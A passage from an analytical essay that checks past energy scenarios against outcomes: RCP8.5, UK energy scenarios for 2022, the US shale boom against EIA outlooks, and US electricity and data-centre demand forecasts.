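That finding depends on projections, not outcomes. The IEA's scenario includes climate policies already in law, while the baselines leave out new policies and in some cases existing ones too, so part of the gap is the effect of policy and not a modelling error. The dispute is also partly about what "business as usual" means. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from a Canadian climate research consortium, takes it to mean current policies without significant further efforts to cut emissions. RCP8.5 looks too high on that definition. It is easier to defend as a picture of a world that never adopted climate policy, and the median AR5 baseline was closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP. But those baselines overestimated economic growth, so agreement among them isn't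 independent support.

Defenders of RCP8.5 also pointed to cumulative emissions. Christopher Schwalm and others argued in 2020 that cumulative emissions up to 2050, under the IEA's current-policies scenario, would be closer to RCP8.5 than to the other RCPs. This is a reasonable measure because warming depends mostly on the cumulative total, but it responds slowly when two paths separate. If emissions grow by 2.5% a year on one path and 1.7% on another, then after fifteen years annual emissions differ by 12% and cumulative emissions by only 6%. Burgess and colleagues also objected that Schwalm and his co-authors assumed far higher emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, than any SSP includes, and that these made up for the shortfall in fossil emissions.

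Another defence of RCP8.5 is that an RCP specifies concentrations of greenhouse gases, and more than one emissions path can lead to the same concentrations. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, argues that if warming weakens forests and other natural stores of carbon, the concentrations in RCP8.5 could occur with about 400 GtC less from human sources, or some forty years of emissions at the 2018 rate. If the estimate is right, RCP8.5 could be too high as a path for emissions and still be possible for the climate, though this would not justify its assumptions about coal.

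The outcomes so far count against RCP8.5 as an expected path, but they cover only a small part of the century, and emissions have switched between slow and fast growth several times before. Burgess and colleagues accept that exploratory studies sometimes use intentionally extreme scenarios. Engineers can still use RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive a very bad case. But subtracting the damage under RCP2.6 from the damage under RCP8.5 will overstate the benefits of climate policy if emissions without further policy would have been much lower than in RCP8.5.

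## UK energy scenarios of 2000 to 2009 against the year 2022

Global emissions stayed inside most scenario ranges partly because regional errors cancelled out. Errors have fewer opportunities to cancel out in scenarios for a single country. British government departments and universities published dozens of energy scenarios in the 2000s, and UK energy demand in 2022 was lower than in almost all of them.

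The evidence comes from the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research partnership whose Manchester group published its own scenarios in 2005. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) compared those scenarios and more than 80 others with what had happened since. A follow-up with the same main title (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) reported how ten experts explained the differences. Two of the five reviewers, Alice Larkin and Sarah Mander, had worked on the 2005 scenarios, so they were partly assessing their own work.

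### Reading 2022 off a straight line

To get a figure for 2022 from each scenario, the reviewers drew a straight line from its base year to its 2050 value. With a base year of 2002, that means

demand in 2022 = demand in 2002 + (20/48) × (demand in 2050 − demand in 2002).

The comparison uses 2022 because that year had the most complete data, and its figures are adjusted because datasets treat aviation and shipping differently. The chart covers only the scenarios with usable data and leaves out variants with duplicate numbers.

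Final energy demand, the energy delivered to homes, businesses and vehicles, fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe) in 2002 to 116 Mtoe in 2022. Extended in a straight line, that decline reaches about 73 Mtoe in 2050, half the 2002 level. A scenario in which demand fell to 116 Mtoe by 2022 and then stayed there would score 134 Mtoe, the 2022 point on a straight line to its 2050 value, and look like an overestimate even though it was exactly right about 2022. A scenario in which demand rose until 2025 and then fell sharply could look more accurate for 2022 than it was. The check therefore shows whether a scenario's average decline to 2050 was steep enough, and only indirectly whether it was right about 2022.

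### One scenario near the outcome

Only Tyndall's Red scenario came close to the actual 116 Mtoe. In many others demand fell, but not as far, and in some it was above 147 Mtoe. The outcome was at or near the bottom of the range, as American energy use in 2000 was at the bottom of the 1970s forecasts.

Red is one of five scenarios in *Decarbonising the UK* (Anderson, Mander and Larkin, 2005), all named after colours so that readers wouldn't judge them by their titles. The team built them by backcasting, which here meant starting from a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and working out how to get there. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios--Part II* (Anderson, Mander and colleagues, 2008) reports that the five range from a halving of energy use by 2050 to a near doubling. Red is at the low end, with the halving that the straight-line method needs for a match.

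All five are goal-seeking scenarios. If a scorer leaves such scenarios out, as seems the right default, the only close match disappears.

Red also reached low demand differently from the UK. In Red, the economy grows fast and growth in aviation is 80% lower than it was in 2005. Aviation's share of UK carbon dioxide emissions actually rose from 6% in 2002 to 10% in 2019. UK demand was low partly because the economy grew more slowly than the modellers had assumed, some manufacturing moved abroad and the pandemic reduced activity, although Gharde and colleagues also attribute much of the fall to better efficiency in homes, industry and services. In their follow-up, they take Red's success as support for exploring deep cuts in demand. That may well be good advice, but one match is weak evidence for it, and the match came partly from slow growth that Red did not include.

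The results for individual sectors and fuels were more varied.

| Quantity | Outcome in 2022 | Scenarios for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Final energy demand | 116 Mtoe, down from 147 in 2002 | One close, most well above, some above 147 |
| Energy for inland transport | About 9% below 2002 | About half were lower than the outcome |
| Electricity's share of household energy | 24%, up from 22% | At least 55% in Tyndall's scenarios |
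| Electricity in transport | 2% of transport fuel | Higher in every scenario with data |
| Renewables | More than ten times the 2002 level | Lower in most scenarios |
| Carbon capture at power stations | None | At scale in most scenarios |

The scenarios tended to overestimate total energy demand, but about half of those with separate transport figures underestimated the energy used to move people and freight. Where one of these still overestimated total demand, it must have overestimated the combined demand from homes, industry and services. Household energy use fell by just under a third in twenty years, but mostly without the switch from gas to electric heating that Tyndall's scenarios relied on.

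### Renewables, coal and carbon capture

A tenfold increase over twenty years is growth of about 12% a year. Most scenarios, though evidently not all, projected slower growth, so the actual outcome for renewables was probably inside the range and near the top. The IEA made a similar but larger error on solar power.

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and burying it underground. Scenario writers in the 2000s mostly attached it to coal plants, so that the country could keep burning coal while cutting emissions. Most of the scenarios had CCS working at scale by 2022. No British power station was using it by then, or by the time the review came out in 2025, and the government's climate advisers expected the first full-scale projects in 2028. Hydrogen also fell short. It supplied around 20% of energy demand across Tyndall's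 early scenarios and appeared in about 40% of the others, but actual use remained close to zero outside industry.

The straight-line method may exaggerate the CCS result. Gharde and colleagues describe the method for energy demand, but they also infer a strong role for coal in 2022 from the 2050 fuel mix, which suggests they applied it to fuels too. If so, a scenario with 24 Mtoe of coal power with CCS in 2050 would be assigned 10 Mtoe in 2022, even if its first plant was not expected until 2030.

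The same problem affects their finding that no scenario was free of both coal and coal with CCS by 2022. Coal generated about a third of British electricity in 2002. On a straight line from there to zero in 2050, 58% of that generation would remain in 2022, so no scenario could have been free of coal by then. Britain still had a coal-fired power station in 2022 and closed its last one, at Ratcliffe-on-Soar, late in 2024. All five of Tyndall's 2005 scenarios still included coal in 2050, which is a more informative comparison because it doesn't depend on the straight line.

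The failure of CCS was strictly within the range, since one Tyndall scenario and apparently a minority of the others did not use it. But the scenarios without CCS kept ordinary coal plants, and those that cut emissions from coal did so with CCS. None had coal leave the system without CCS ever being deployed, which is what happened.

### How many scenarios eighty scenarios are

For 80 exchangeable scenarios, the 2/(N + 1) baseline gives a 2.5% chance of a miss. The chance that the outcome would rank lowest or second lowest is also 2.5%. Taken literally, the demand result was a one-in-forty accident. (The true baseline is somewhat higher, since the chart shows only some of the scenarios.)

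It is much more likely that the 80 scenarios were not independent. If they came from ten exercises, each with eight scenarios that had nearly the same demand, they would behave like ten independent draws, and the chance that the outcome would fall outside their range would be 2/11, or 18%. If they came from four groups of similar scenarios, the chance would be 40%.

British scenarios came in large batches. One project at the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) produced 32 of them with the same set of linked models, including a version of MARKAL, a program that finds the cheapest way to meet a country's energy needs under given limits. A later review of UKERC scenarios found that most assumed the country would meet its climate goals, and warned that too narrow a range of teams and techniques would limit what the centre could explore. The point about batches holds even if Tyndall's sample doesn't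 include all 32.

All the scenarios shared some assumptions. Gharde and colleagues note that none used substantially lower economic activity to reduce demand. Weaker growth than expected then pushed demand below every group's scenarios, so counting groups could not have given the right odds. A modeller at the workshop also recalled that even in 2009, authoritative reports expected offshore wind to stay expensive. One such wrong cost estimate can make the renewables figures too low in dozens of scenarios.

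The scenarios were too optimistic about CCS and too pessimistic about renewables and saving energy. In the workshop report, Gharde and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone would have produced a more even spread of errors, so the pattern must reflect a preference for technologies that fit the existing economy. The preference may be real, and several participants traced it to the government departments that commissioned the early studies. But three shared errors could fit this pattern by chance, however many scenarios repeat them.

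### Whether scenario writers varied the right things

An older study, *Energy scenario choices* by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, examined twelve British scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 and found that the factors that separated the scenarios were mostly not the ones that ended up mattering.

Teams built the exercises around the concerns of their time. After the oil crises of the 1970s, they varied growth, energy saving and fuel prices. They began to add cases without nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and climate targets in the late 1990s. Over the same period, the government privatised the gas and electricity industries, heavy industry closed or moved abroad, and power companies switched from coal to gas. The 2008 crisis, six years after the last exercise, cut energy demand. None of the exercises of the 1980s and 1990s covered the change in who ran the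 energy system, and none of the twelve included a recession. In many of them, nuclear power either expanded freely or disappeared, but neither happened.

Gas is the most instructive of these because engineers already knew how to build gas-fired power stations, but the consensus was that gas was too valuable to burn for electricity. Trutnevyte and colleagues call this an "unexpected known". Only one scenario of its time anticipated the role of gas, and it did so almost by accident. In 1982, modellers at the University of Birmingham ran a case without nuclear power, and their model used gas instead. Britain kept its nuclear plants, so the scenario's premise was wrong.

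Seven of the twelve exercises gave full figures for primary energy demand, and their combined range contained the actual trend. The official projections of 1995 and 2000 each had a range that did not contain it. The 1995 edition combined three rates of economic growth, from 1.75% to 2.75% a year, with two oil prices, and stated that the six cases were expected to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns". The 2000 edition reused this design, so its failure adds little independent evidence.

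The pooled range was wide because the people who produced the scenarios disagreed. When the government published a single high forecast in 1978, a research institute and the campaign group Friends of the Earth responded with scenarios of much lower demand. The demand that Friends of the Earth projected looked extreme at the time but was closer to the eventual path than the government's revised projections of 1979. The Birmingham team took assumptions from both sides and got the widest range of any single exercise. The government's 1979 revision also took account of its critics, but it covered a much narrower range than the debate had.

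The scenarios from a handful of organisations that disagreed with each other comfortably covered the outcome, while more than 80 scenarios from the 2000s barely reached it. The comparison is loose because one study uses primary energy and the other final energy. Trutnevyte and colleagues also class the research institute's, Friends of the Earth's and Birmingham's scenarios as normative, and without them the pooled range would probably have missed the outcome too. In both 1979 and 2005, the low-demand scenarios in the British range came mainly from people who were arguing for low demand.

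### Whether optimism about carbon capture was reasonable

The experts who met in February 2026 disagreed most sharply about CCS. A climate policy researcher noted that it dealt with only 0.03% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2024, and thought its main function had been to delay regulation.

A researcher who models energy, the environment and the economy together countered that it had been perfectly reasonable to expect coal with CCS to succeed, because oil companies had long injected carbon dioxide into wells to push out more oil, and the rest was "just pipes and compressors". Gharde and colleagues had themselves noted that every component was commercially proven by the early 2000s. A CCS specialist thought the two were partly talking about different things, because "CCS" covers many systems at different stages of readiness.

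The low figure for 2024 doesn't settle what a modeller should have believed in 2005, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. But the modeller's case was incomplete, because proven components are evidence that a plant would work, not that anyone would pay for one. A coal plant costs more to run with capture equipment than without it, so the technology depended on governments to require or subsidise it for decades.

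The dispute matters less for a scenario set than it seems to. If CCS had deserved a 70% chance in 2005 of operating at scale by 2022, optimism would have been justified, but a set of 80 scenarios reflecting those odds would still have needed about 24 in which CCS failed, including some in which coal declined anyway. Coal's decline was conceivable beforehand. The CCS specialist credited it to European rules, above all the Large Combustion Plant Directive, and suspected that many people would have doubted such a change was possible before those rules. But an earlier round of the rules had already led British modellers to consider limits on pollution from coal plants in 1994, so the end of coal looks more like another unexpected known than a complete surprise.

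The modeller who defended the old confidence in CCS was "absolutely certain" that scenario teams are now repeating the pattern with technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and called current results for them "totally fantastical". In the Climate Change Committee's 2025 advice to the government, burning biomass with CCS offsets around 40% of remaining emissions in 2050.

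## US shale gas and tight oil

British scenario writers of the 1980s overlooked gas-fired power stations, which engineers already knew how to build. American forecasters made a similar mistake about gas production. In 2005 the United States produced 18.1 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) of natural gas, no more than in 1993, and companies were preparing to import much more by ship. By 2021 production had nearly doubled to 34.1 Tcf, and the country exported far more gas than it imported. US crude oil production rose from 1.9 billion barrels in 2005 to 4.5 billion in 2019.

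The common claim that the US shale gas and tight oil boom lay outside every scenario is nearly true for gas. For oil, it depends on which editions of the Annual Energy Outlook one counts.

### How drillers made shale pay

Shale is a fine-grained rock that holds oil and gas in tiny, poorly connected pores. In a conventional field, the oil or gas has moved into more porous rock and flows to a well fairly easily, but in shale it hardly moves. Shale gas is gas produced directly from this rock, and tight oil is oil from shale and similarly dense rocks. Geologists had long known that both were abundant, but an ordinary vertical well usually released too little to cover its cost.

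Hydraulic fracturing and horizontal drilling made shale gas cheaper to produce. In hydraulic fracturing, a crew pumps water, sand and chemicals down the well at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open. In horizontal drilling, the driller turns the well sideways to follow the layer of shale. A vertical well through a layer 100 metres thick touches 100 metres of shale, while a well that runs along the layer for 2,000 metres touches twenty times as much. The horizontal well costs more, but far less than twenty times as much, so each cubic foot of gas costs less.

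In the late 1990s, Mitchell Energy developed a cheap way to fracture the Barnett Shale in Texas. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and combined Mitchell's method with horizontal wells. According to EIA, from about 2008, longer horizontal sections, better fracturing and higher recovery rates lowered costs further than EIA's model had allowed for.

### Four editions against 2015 and 2020

The table compares reference cases from four editions of the outlook with the outcomes, using figures from EIA's 2022 review. Prices are what power plants paid per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat), not adjusted for inflation. A negative import figure means net exports.

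| Quantity | 2004 edition | 2006 edition | 2010 edition | 2012 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas production in 2015, Tcf | 21.6 | 20.4 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Gas production in 2020, Tcf | 23.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 33.5 |
| Net gas imports in 2015, Tcf | 6.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Net gas imports in 2020, Tcf | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.7 |
| Crude oil in 2015, million barrels | 2,018 | 2,133 | 2,108 | 2,244 | 3,442 |
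| Crude oil in 2020, million barrels | 1,808 | 2,025 | 2,239 | 2,444 | 4,130 |
| Gas price in 2015 | $6.50 | $6.51 | $6.77 | $4.90 | $3.27 |
| Gas price in 2020 | $7.78 | $7.90 | $7.85 | $5.55 | $2.40 |

Every projection in the table was too low for production and too high for imports and prices. The 32 errors largely reflect a single mistake, because cheap shale gas raises production, cuts imports and lowers prices.

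The 2004 edition projected that the US would use 30.4 Tcf of gas in 2020, almost exactly the actual 30.5 Tcf, but it was wrong about where the gas would come from. Production was 9.7 Tcf higher than projected and net imports were 9.2 Tcf lower, errors that a comparison of consumption alone would miss.

US gas production in 2020 was 41% above the reference case projection in EIA's 2004 edition and about two-thirds above the one in the 2010 edition. EIA's side cases seldom differ from the reference case by that much. The agency's latest review finds that gas production grew faster than in nearly all cases.

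The wellhead price of gas in 2015 was far below all three technology cases in EIA's 2005 outlook. In a presentation of that outlook, EIA showed 2015 prices under rapid, normal and slow technical progress, which ranged only from $3.81 to $4.27 per thousand cubic feet in 2003 dollars. Power plants paid about $2.60 per million Btu in 2015, in the same dollars, and a thousand cubic feet of gas contains roughly a million Btu. That price included transport, so the wellhead price must have been even lower.

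The pandemic depressed demand in 2020, which exaggerates some of the errors for that year. Gas for power plants cost $4.98 in 2021, which reduces the 2012 edition's price error from 131% to 18%. But production in 2021 was still a third above that edition's projection.

Unexpectedly high oil prices do not fully explain why tight oil production exceeded projections. The 2004 edition projected that imported crude would cost about $30 a barrel in 2012, but it actually cost $101, and high prices encourage drilling. However, the 2012 edition overestimated oil prices in every year from 2012 to 2015, and its projection of crude production in 2015 was still 35% too low. Gas production was also higher than projected even though prices were lower, which suggests cheaper supply rather than stronger demand.

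### When the projections caught up

Comparing projections for 2015 or 2020 favors later editions, because they had fewer years to project. For a fairer comparison, the next table gives the error in each reference case five years after the edition's date.

| Edition | Year projected | Error in gas production | Error in crude oil production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2009 | −2% | +13% |
| 2006 | 2011 | −17% | +4% |
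| 2008 | 2013 | −20% | −19% |
| 2010 | 2015 | −29% | −39% |
| 2012 | 2017 | −10% | −31% |
| 2014 | 2019 | −16% | −22% |
| 2016 | 2021 | −9% | −16% |

The 2010 edition had the largest errors, although the boom had begun by then. Gas production had risen by 14% from 2005 to 2009, but the reference case projected that it would fall until 2013. EIA then raised its projections in most editions, but production kept exceeding them. By the 2016 edition the errors were much smaller, but the projections were still too low.

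The 2013 edition of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* was the first to project net gas exports for 2020 in its reference case. The 2015 edition projected that the United States would become a net exporter in 2017, as it did. EIA seems to have overlooked this correct projection. *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018) states that every edition before 2018 projected net imports for 2017, and *Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) Retrospective Review* (2020) repeats the claim for the 1998 to 2017 editions. However, the figures in the agency's 2022 review show that the 2015 edition projected net exports of 0.46 Tcf for 2017. The next two editions went back to projecting small net imports for that year.

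The reference cases were slower to anticipate petroleum exports. Those from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would be a net importer through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019. Part of that error came from assuming that laws would not change, because Congress repealed restrictions on crude oil exports at the end of 2015.

EIA's high and low supply cases mostly bracketed oil production but not gas production. Cases that vary the size of the resource became routine only after tight oil was well established, so the oil result doesn't show that EIA's range contained the boom in advance. In 2018, EIA still said that "recent" outlooks had included such cases.

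### The import terminals

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. The receiving port needs a terminal with storage tanks and equipment to turn the liquid back into gas. In the early 2000s, companies proposed many such terminals for the United States.

Official projections supported companies' plans to build LNG import terminals. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2004* (2004) lists the terminals that companies had proposed across North America by December 2003. After almost four years of high gas prices, EIA now projected greater dependence on costlier supplies such as LNG. Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA annual outlook sees higher natural gas prices* (2003) reported that EIA had doubled its projection of LNG imports from the year before. The 2005 edition of the outlook projected that these imports would rise from 0.6 trillion cubic feet in 2004 to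 6.4 trillion in 2025.

A year later EIA cut that figure to 4.1 Tcf because stronger demand for gas in the rest of the world made LNG more expensive, not because it expected cheap gas at home. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005) still projected that net LNG imports would rise to 2.65 Tcf by 2012, with another 2.20 Tcf imported by pipeline. Actual net imports from both sources totaled 1.52 Tcf in 2012.

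Sabine Pass in Louisiana and Freeport in Texas opened as import terminals for liquefied natural gas in 2008, and Cameron in Louisiana followed in 2009. All three were little used, and the import business failed within a few years. Their owners later added plants to liquefy American gas for export, and the existing tanks, docks and pipelines kept some of their value. Sabine Pass shipped its first cargo of this gas in February 2016.

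The projections' influence on these investments is hard to establish. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2005* notes that public and private planners use its projections, but investors could also see the high prices. EIA was tracking the companies' proposals when it made its projections, so the proposals may also have influenced the projections. Oil companies drew similar conclusions from their own analysis. Kurt Cobb, in Resilience's *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply* (2012), recalls that a 2006 ExxonMobil presentation assumed North America would need considerable LNG imports in the following decade.

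Cobb argues that underestimating oil supply is harmless to most people because the extra supply lowers prices. Underestimating gas supply was likewise harmless to households and factories, and cheap gas also displaced coal from power stations. But it harmed the owners of import terminals, who needed American gas to stay scarce. A single case with net imports near zero would have shown them what they could lose. The large revisions between editions also showed that the import figures were much less certain than they appeared in any one edition.

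### Why the side cases were too close together

The outlook's preface describes its projections as trend forecasts "given known technology". It lists technological breakthroughs, severe weather and strikes among the events that nobody can anticipate. The side cases could therefore vary the pace of technical progress, but they stayed close to the methods and costs of the time.

A hypothetical example shows how scenarios that vary costs only slightly can miss a surge in shale production. Suppose companies can produce 20 Tcf a year of ordinary gas for less than $4 per thousand cubic feet, and another 15 Tcf from shale for $6, while the market price is $5. In the reference case, costs fall by 1% a year, so shale gas costs $5.43 after ten years. In the rapid-technology case, they fall by 1.5% a year, and it costs $5.16. Shale gas is unprofitable in both cases, so their production projections are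 nearly identical. If a new method halves the cost to $3, companies can produce all 15 Tcf at a profit, and the price falls. Real deposits vary in cost, so the change is less abrupt, but testing small changes in cost still reveals little about how much production could grow once a large resource becomes profitable.

Much of the concern at the time was also about scarcity. In February 2004 Barbara Cubin, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked EIA to study low gas supply. EIA reran its 2004 outlook with no additional gas from Alaska, no significant growth in gas from tight sands and other nonconventional sources, and no more than three additional LNG terminals. It tested each restriction separately and then all three together. Gas production from nonconventional sources later grew significantly.

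Outside analysts held similar views. In 2003 the National Petroleum Council, which advises the energy secretary, published two scenarios, Reactive Path and Balanced Future. According to EIA's *Natural Gas Markets*, both assumed new policies that would "move beyond the status quo". They explored how government might respond to a tight gas market, and did not differ over whether the cost of shale gas would collapse. A few years later, *United States Natural Gas Prices to 2015*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, described a flat to slightly declining market with a perennial gap between domestic production and demand.

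The agency's recent errors were also a misleading guide, because the largest were overestimates. Its 2001 edition had put gas production in 2005 15% too high. Among the outlooks since 1994, no reference case had fallen more than about 6% below actual production in any year up to 2004, while some had been as much as 20% above it. An interval built from those errors would have extended further below the projection than above it, and would have missed the boom. EIA responded to the errors by lowering its projections, just before production began to rise. For 2015, the 2001 edition was only 3% too low, far closer than any of the four editions in the first table. This was partly luck, because it overestimated consumption by 15% and projected net imports of 5.5 Tcf.

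### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

One argument that the boom was foreseeable is that the technology was old. Companies had been fracturing wells since the late 1940s. The federal government had funded research on gas from eastern shales since the 1970s, and from 1980 it gave producers of unconventional gas a tax credit. EIA is part of the Department of Energy, which ran much of the shale research.

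EIA's 2004 outlook already included a table of shale gas production by region and basin up to 2025. Petroleum News reported that the 2006 edition projected unconventional sources would supply 45% of US gas production in 2030. Shale gas was therefore another "unexpected known", already in the projections but as a costly supplement to declining fields.

However, a forecaster could also reasonably have expected more slow progress, because after some 25 years of publicly funded research and tax credits, total gas production in 2005 was still no higher than in 1993. Even in December 2012, with the boom well under way, Cobb, writing for Resilience, doubted that fracturing was a miracle technology, partly because it was 60 years old. Shale wells decline quickly, and he argued that drillers would need ever more rigs and much higher prices to keep production growing. Over the next nine years, annual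 production rose by 42%, and in 2020 power plants paid less for gas than they had in 2012.

It seems fairer to criticize EIA for not modeling a shale boom in 2004 than for not expecting one. Exploratory scenarios can include developments that forecasters consider unlikely, and the boom required no unknown invention. EIA had already run its model with nonconventional gas failing to grow. It could also have run the opposite case, with production costs falling by half, and shown investors the effect on prices and imports.

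The excuse is much weaker for the 2010 edition. By then the new wells were producing, gas prices had fallen by almost half in a year, and forecasters only had to consider that the technology might continue to improve.

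## US electricity demand, from flat years to data centres

Forecasts of American electricity demand have missed in both directions, unlike EIA's shale forecasts, which erred in one direction for more than a decade. Utilities projected far too much growth in the 1970s, slightly too little around 1990, too much again in the 2000s and too little in 2022. Most of these forecasts are single figures, so one can measure their errors but not check whether outcomes fell inside a range. Data centres are an exception, because researchers have published scenarios of their electricity use since 2007.

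### The NERC fan

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC, now a Corporation), which oversees the reliability of the grid, published a projection of electricity demand every year from 1974. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) note that the projections had proved too high and that NERC had lowered the projected growth rate every year. When each projection is drawn as a line starting from the demand of the time, the lines spread out like the ribs of a fan.

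NREL, the federal renewable energy laboratory, plotted the ten-year growth rates that utilities reported to NERC. Every second year looks like this:

| Year of forecast | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected growth per year | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

At 5.7% a year, demand doubles in twelve and a half years. At 1.9% it takes 37.

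From 1977 to 1989 utilities cut their ten-year forecast eleven times, left it unchanged once and never raised it. Forecasters who use all the available information shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to cut the forecast next year, they should cut it now. If cuts and increases were equally likely, the probability of all eleven changes being cuts would be 1 in 2,048. Each edition covered a decade that began a year later, so part of the decline could reflect a slowdown that forecasters correctly anticipated. But consecutive editions had nine of their ten years in common, so it seems much more likely that utilities accepted the new trend gradually.

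National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* examined the forecasts of 1974 to 1983 and suggested that the economy had slowed unexpectedly and that utilities had misjudged the effect of higher electricity prices. Utilities may have thought the higher prices were temporary, or they may have underestimated how much customers would cut back. Either mistake would make a forecast too high, so the demand figures alone don't show which one a utility made. For example, if the price rises by 50% and stays there, and the price elasticity is 0.5, demand ends up 18% lower than it would have been. A utility that expects the price to return to its old level will project 22% too much demand, and one that gets the price right but assumes an elasticity of 0.2 will project 13% too much.

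By the end of the fan, the forecasts had fallen too low, although the fan is usually described as a series of overestimates. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, shows that electricity use grew by an average of 3.0% a year in the 1980s and 2.4% in the 1990s. The 1980 forecast was 4.0% a year, which would put demand about 10% too high after ten years. The 1990 forecast was 2.0%, which would put it about 4% too low. These comparisons are approximate because the forecast periods don't exactly match the calendar decades. By 1992, according to NREL, utilities had stopped cutting their projections and raised them slightly because demand was exceeding them.

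In another publication, NREL reports that most long-term projections at the time were for growth of 2% a year or less, with only small differences between them. A planner who used those differences to measure uncertainty would have had a very narrow range, and growth in the 1990s would have been above it.

"NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball" went further, contending that NERC consistently underestimated growth. A reader objected in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* that projections of peak demand assume average temperatures, while the recorded peak depends on the actual temperature. That is a fair objection to judging any forecast by a single summer, but the weather can't explain a gap that lasts ten years.

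### The flat years

Growth in electricity use then slowed to 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s. Wilson and colleagues label the first decade with compact fluorescent lamps and the second with LEDs. Industrial customers bought 1,064 TWh in 2000, which is still their record, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., set its summer peak record of 166,929 megawatts in 2006. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026) reports that this record still stood in January 2026.

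A utility that expected demand to grow 2% a year when it actually grew 0.2% would have overestimated demand by almost 20% after a decade. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues checked long-term forecasts made in the mid-2000s by twelve utilities in the western United States and found that most had overestimated growth in both consumption and peak demand. EIA's projections of national electricity sales were also too high more often than not.

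In the summary of a 2016 report, Berkeley Lab suggests that utilities' decisions to buy or build power plants may depend on things other than demand growth, so accurate forecasts may matter less than people generally believe. It recommends prioritizing managing uncertainty over developing more complex forecasting methods, and using the high and low sensitivity cases to improve purchasing. For example, a utility that might need 400 megawatts in ten years can build one large plant now, or build four small ones in turn and stop after two if demand stays flat. Building in stages may cost more per megawatt, but it depends much less on the forecast.

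This advice comes from a period of overestimates, when a utility could often correct its mistake by postponing a project. Since 2022 the problem has been underestimates, which are harder to correct when new plants and lines take longer to build than the customers' buildings.

### Seven times the growth in three years

American grid planners file demand forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and Grid Strategies adds them up. The table shows how much planners expected the national summer peak to grow over the following five years.

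| Year of filings | Five-year growth in summer peak |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW as filed, 127 GW with later updates |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

The increase in the last year is smaller than it looks because the 2025 figure includes a 16 GW update from the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states. 127 GW is the fairer comparison, and it gives an increase of about 31%. The 2025 edition was still the newest on Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page in August 2026.

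In its 2024 assessment, NERC projected that summer peak demand would grow by 132 GW over ten years. In its 2025 assessment, published in January 2026, it projected 224 GW, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Utility Dive reports that this growth would put the summer peak 24% above its 2025 level, and that NERC expects winter demand to grow by 246 GW. A FERC official was still citing 224 GW as the latest figure on 22 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). The five-year and ten-year forecasts differ in coverage, but together they suggest that planners expect roughly three-quarters of the decade's growth in the first five years, possibly because customers who want power soon are easier to identify than those who will want it in 2034.

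Texas accounts for about a third of the five-year growth. In 2022 the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, forecast a peak of 85 GW in 2030, and by 2025 it had raised that forecast to 139 GW. The higher figure includes about 8 GW for making hydrogen, which changes in federal policy could eliminate. No other planner expects much demand from hydrogen. Nationally, Wilson and colleagues attribute about 90 GW of the growth to data centres, 30 GW to industry, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else, including electric cars and heating.

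Planners also expect annual electricity use to grow by 32% by 2030, proportionally much more than the peak. The relation between the two is the load factor, average use divided by peak use. The new demand comes to 1,394 TWh a year on top of 166 GW of new peak, so its load factor is

1,394,000 GWh ÷ (166 GW × 8,760 hours) = 96%.

The load factor, which is average use as a share of peak use, is about 60% for the whole American system. Dominion, the utility that serves the country's largest cluster of data centres, measured 82% for the large ones. If all 90 GW of new data centres ran at 80%, they would use about 630 TWh a year. That would leave about 760 TWh of the forecast growth in annual use for the other 76 GW of growth in peak demand. Those customers would need a load factor of 115%, so much of their new use would have to fall outside peak hours. Electric heating can add such use in a system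 that peaks in summer. Wilson and colleagues suspect that some planners also assumed load factors near 100% for large customers, and call such factors unrealistic. The forecasts for peak and annual use could each be defended, but it is difficult to believe both.

### Data centres: too high, then too low

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store and process information for users elsewhere. In 2006 they used 61 TWh, or 1.5% of US electricity, according to Berkeley Lab's *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2008). The Environmental Protection Agency sent that report, the first of several with a range of scenarios, to Congress in August 2007.

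| Published | Year projected | Projected use | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|
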